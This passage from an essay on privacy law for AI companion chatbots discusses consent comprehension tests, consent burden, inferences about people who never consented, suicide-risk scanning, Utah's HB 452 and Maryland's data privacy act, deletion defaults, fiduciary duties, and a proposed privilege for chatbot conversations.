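| **Passed within two tries** | No second try | 54.2% | 43.6% |
| **Agreed that the time felt like a burden** | 17.4% | 31.2% | 43.6% |

The slides probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the first row suggests. Average scores did not differ reliably among the six formats. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference in pass rates was between the slides and the short pages with explanations. The slides also took longer to read, with a median of 70 seconds against 10 for plain text.

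In the three formats with ordinary consent, where parents could consent whatever their score on the comprehension test, 107 of the 110 who failed still consented. Most parents given the plain-text policy said they had read and understood it, but fewer than one in five passed. Across all formats, 87.4% of the parents who passed consented, so understanding the policy did not deter many of them. The parents were paid participants making a hypothetical decision about a children's website, and they might be more careful with data about their own grief.

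Frischmann and Rajtmajer think such tests are affordable, because companies already use similar ones in staff training. The failure rate is a greater difficulty, since nearly half the parents who saw the slides still failed after two tries. A companion app that required this test for access would turn away many people, some of them in distress. Requiring it only for model training would avoid this, because people who failed or skipped the test could still use the app, and their chats would stay out of training.

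### Thousands of requests

Solove's other main objection is that people face too many consent requests. Thousands of organisations hold data about each person, and separate consent for each purpose multiplies the requests. He cites an older estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take about 201 hours a year. People respond by clicking whatever makes the request disappear, as the cookie experiments showed. Solove thinks opt-in consent can make matters worse, because a company with a recorded "yes" may feel entitled to do more with the data.

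Ella Corren, a legal scholar at Berkeley, calls the work of giving consent the "consent burden" and wants regulators to count it as they count the cost of regulation to firms. *Americans Can't Consent* (2023), a University of Pennsylvania report on what people know about the commercial use of their data, concludes that informed consent at scale is a myth.

This objection is weaker for emotional data than for cookies. Most people confide in one or two chatbots, not thousands, and could answer three or four questions about each carefully. Richards and Hartzog argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* that digital consent is most valid when choices are rare, people can easily imagine the possible harm, and they have reason to take the decision seriously.

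A request to let a companion remember someone's health problems could meet all three conditions. A training switch in a settings menu meets the first but probably not the others, since many people can't picture what training on their chats would do to them. The sale of a company that holds intimate data comes closest to meeting them, because it is rare, alarming and hard to treat as routine. Richards recommended fresh consent as ombudsman in the 23andMe bankruptcy, so he evidently thinks consent is worth asking for in the right conditions.

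### The cost of deciding for people

If consent often fails, the law could instead decide which uses to allow. Solove (2012) warned against this in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, because although consent is often not meaningful, overriding it denies people the freedom to choose even more directly.

A father whose child has died may want his conversations used to train a model so that it will answer other bereaved parents better. He understands what he is agreeing to, and it matters to him. A ban on training with emotional data would protect many people who never noticed the training setting, but it would also override his choice.

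The law overrides adults' choices in other areas, such as dangerous drugs and products, but Solove thinks doing so for every use of data would require the government to micromanage. He would keep consent but limit what it permits. Under his "murky consent", agreement would give a company only a weak licence to use data, subject to four duties. The company would have to ask for consent in a way that suited the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks to them and to society.

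Frischmann and Rajtmajer reject this compromise because it tolerates consent that isn't real. Solove's duties would protect the majority who click without reading, but would give the father's considered decision no more weight than a careless click. A law could apply the duties to everyone and give more weight to choices that people demonstrably understood.

Barocas and Nissenbaum suggest a similar combination, based on medicine. An ethics board decides that a study's risks are reasonable before researchers ask patients to join, so patients are not offered choices that nobody should have to face. Chatbot users usually have no such board, so they have to rely on their own consent for protection.

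### When a choice affects other people

Barocas and Nissenbaum also dispute the assumption that a choice affects only the person who makes it. The retailer Target studied what customers on its baby shower registry tended to buy, then looked for the same pattern among all its other customers. The women it identified as probably pregnant had not told Target they were pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's disclosures expose everyone who resembles them.

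The same thing could happen with moods. If a company trained a classifier on mood ratings like those Replika collected, it could label the moods of people who had never rated anything and had refused every optional use. Once enough people had agreed, one more refusal would hardly affect what the company could infer. A person's refusal could still stop the company from using her own chats, but only a rule against making or using the inference would protect her from the label.

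**A partner's depression.** Suppose that, months before the break-up, the woman in Dublin had written to the invented companion app Mira, "Conor has been depressed since he lost his job." Mira would then hold health data about Conor, who is identifiable through the woman's account. She cannot consent on his behalf.

The GDPR doesn't apply to what she does for purely personal reasons, but it does apply to Mira, which therefore needs an Article 9 exception for Conor's data. He has not given explicit consent, and none of the other exceptions fits well. On a strict reading, every chatbot that stores such a message breaks the law, and so does every email service. Regulators seem very unlikely to enforce that reading, because people can't talk about their lives without talking about others.

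Asking Conor for consent would make things worse, because it would tell him that his partner discusses him with a chatbot, which could put her in danger if he were violent. Giving him a copy of what Mira holds about him could also expose his partner, although Article 15 lets a company withhold information to protect other people's rights. Mira would also have to search its users' chats for his name to find everything about him.

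Whether Maryland's privacy act protects Conor depends on which part applies. The Maryland Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland* explains that a company may handle sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a service requested by the person the data is about. Conor requested nothing, so this rule seems to forbid storing information about his depression at all. But the act does not protect "publicly available information." CCIA, a technology trade association, notes in its *Summary Maryland Online Data Privacy Act* (2024) that this includes what a company learns from someone the person told, unless that person restricted it to a specific audience. If Conor never asked his partner to keep his depression to herself, a company could argue that it counts as public.

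The best protection for Conor is a limit on what Mira may do with the message, which would work even if he didn't know the message existed. Mira could use the message to answer his partner and remember it for her, but could not build a profile of him, sell the information or train on it with his name attached.

### When waiting for consent could cost a life

Suppose a man opens Mira for the first time at three in the morning and writes that he doesn't expect to live until daylight. He hasn't answered any consent questions. Mira can wait a week to ask whether his messages may be used for training, but checking them for suicide risk a week later would be useless.

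The company can respond to such a message in several ways, which affect his privacy to very different degrees. Its software can detect the risk and have the chatbot offer a crisis line, which only he sees. Its staff can read the conversation. It can also alert a friend or call the police, who may come to his home.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an app has a million users and 1,500 of them are seriously considering suicide in a given week. If one user in ten refuses a check for suicide risk, the check will miss about 150 of those 1,500, or more if people at risk refuse more often. Now suppose the check covers everyone, finds 95% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so about seven in eight alarms will be false. Showing a helpline number to thousands of people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the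 police to their homes could do serious harm.

The case for scanning without consent is therefore strong for detection and replying in the chat, but much weaker for contacting outsiders. A provider could ask users in advance whom to alert, as OpenAI does with its optional trusted contact, and contact others without agreement only when someone is in immediate danger. Similarly, therapists normally explain at the start that confidentiality has limits, so clients can decide what to say with that in mind.

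The best argument against compulsory scanning is that some people use a chatbot to say that they think about dying without anyone reacting, and they may stop talking about it if they know that software is checking. It is also unclear how many deaths such checks prevent. Both are reasons to keep the check separate from everything else, so that a provider can't use a risk score for advertising or training and has to delete it soon afterwards. In the EU, a compulsory check would also need a law that permits it, as explained in connection with Mira's notice.

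### Utah and Maryland

Two American states restrict some uses of data even when the user agrees. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), adopted as HB 452, contains the state's rules for mental health chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* traces them partly to an agreement under which Utah supervised the trial of a student mental health chatbot. The rules ban selling or sharing "user input", which includes what a user says about a partner.

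The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) covers many kinds of companies, not just chatbot suppliers. Manatt's *Now in Effect* explains that the Act's limit on sensitive data applies "regardless of consent", whereas other states let companies collect more if the consumer agrees. The table assumes that the user has agreed to each use.

| Use | Utah | Maryland |
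|---|---|---|
| **Selling chats to a data broker** | Banned | Banned for sensitive data |
| **Choosing advertisements from chats** | Banned, except for the chatbot itself | Banned for sensitive data unless strictly necessary for the service |
| **Training the provider's own model** | No restriction | Same as for advertisements |
| **Passing chats to a company that buys the provider** | Banned on the wording of the law | Not a "sale", but the strict-necessity rule may apply |
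| **What a user says about a partner** | Protected as user input | Unclear |

Both laws protect people who never read a notice or open a settings menu. Utah's wording could also matter in a bankruptcy, because it makes no exception for selling the whole company. Maryland's definition of a sale excludes mergers and bankruptcies, the situation Character.AI's users now face.

The Utah law may prevent some sharing that users want. Its exceptions cover health care providers who request information with the user's consent, health plans when the user asks, and contractors that keep the chatbot working. None of them covers emergencies. Read literally, the law would stop a supplier from telling paramedics that a user was about to harm herself, or from telling her sister, even if the user had named her sister as a contact. A court might well interpret the law to allow this, but legislators could remove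 the doubt by adding a sentence. The law also defines scientific research but makes no exception for it.

Maryland's weakness is its definition of health data, which covers only personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health status. A message about crying every night isn't covered until the company uses it that way. The GDPR avoids this gap because whether data is sensitive doesn't depend on the company's purpose. Where the Maryland rule applies, it would also stop the bereaved father from volunteering chats about his own depression for training.

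There is little evidence so far that either law has changed what companies do. Utah's took effect in May 2025, and Maryland's has applied to data handling only since April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance*, companies can't comply simply by rewriting their disclosures, and enforcement will probably settle how far the rules reach. Utah's fines are up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can also make a supplier give up money it earned by breaking the law. Maryland's penalties reach $10,000, or $25,000 for repeat violations.

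### Deletion by default

A law could also make providers delete conversations after a set time unless the user chose to keep them. This would protect people from events that no consent screen mentions, because nobody can steal, sell or demand in court a chat that no longer exists. If Character.AI deleted chats after 90 days, a buyer taking over on 31 December 2026 would receive conversations from early October onwards, rather than possibly several years of them. The rule also wouldn't require software to decide which chats are emotional.

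A deletion rule would hurt people who value the record. Someone might want to reread a conversation from the week her mother died, and a companion chatbot would lose what she had told it unless it kept a separate list of facts. Families who sue over a suicide may find that the evidence is gone, so the rule would need an exception once someone threatens a lawsuit. Deleting chats also would not change models already trained on them, and it would not remove labels derived from them unless the rule covered those too.

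The evidence for this rule is indirect. The cookie experiments suggest that most people leave defaults alone, so a deletion default would probably affect far more chats than a delete button does. Google's 18-month default for Gemini shows that a large provider can delete chats automatically. A shorter period would protect users better but give them less time to save what they wanted.

### Duties of loyalty and confidentiality

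A duty of loyalty would require a provider to put users' interests before its own when the two conflict. It would cover conduct that nobody thought to ban in advance. A provider would breach the duty if its companion begged a lonely user to stay, or if the provider raised the price after she described how much she depended on the companion, even if she had accepted terms that allowed both.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers towards the people who confide in them. Richards and Hartzog propose trust as an alternative to relying too heavily on consent. The Data Care Act, first introduced in the US Senate in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online providers, but Congress has not passed it.

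In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a company can't be loyal to users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from using people's data. Their objection is serious for apps that earn more the longer people stay. A legislature could decide that the duty to users comes first, but courts would then have to work out, case by case, which features served users. Companies would have little guidance in the meantime, and small ones might avoid emotional conversations.

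A duty of confidentiality is narrower and easier to apply. It would stop a provider from passing on what it learned from conversations, even if its terms allowed it, and it could protect a user's partner as well as the user. Therapists have worked under such duties for generations, which shows the duty is workable. But therapists can also lose their licences, so their record is weak evidence of how a software company would behave.

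### A privilege for AI conversations

The rules above mostly restrict companies, whereas a legal privilege would restrict courts by keeping a person's conversations with a chatbot out of evidence unless she agreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued for something like the protection people have when they talk to a therapist or lawyer. Consent provides no comparable protection, as the order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations showed.

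The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Jaffee v. Redmond* partly supports the idea. The Court thought that patients would not speak freely without a privilege, and that much of the evidence the privilege kept out of court would never have existed without it. Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed, pointing out that people had long taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders without a privilege. He doubted that many avoided counselling for fear of a lawsuit. His argument is stronger for chatbots, because millions of people already confide in them without a privilege.

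A privilege could also hide evidence against the provider. If a family claimed that an AI companion had encouraged their son to kill himself, the chats would be the main proof. The family could release them if the privilege belonged to the user and passed to them when he died, but the company could refuse if the privilege belonged to it. Legislators would also need to decide whether the privilege covered all conversations, including requests for recipes, or only those in which someone was seeking help. The Court in *Jaffee* said that the therapist's privilege must sometimes give way when only disclosure can prevent serious harm, and a chatbot privilege would need the same limit.

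Privileges normally protect only communications made in confidence. Providers that have staff read some chats and train models on others would have difficulty calling those chats confidential. A legislature could therefore offer the privilege only for chats that the provider doesn't use for training, advertising or routine human review, so companies that wanted courts to protect their users' chats would have to give up those uses.
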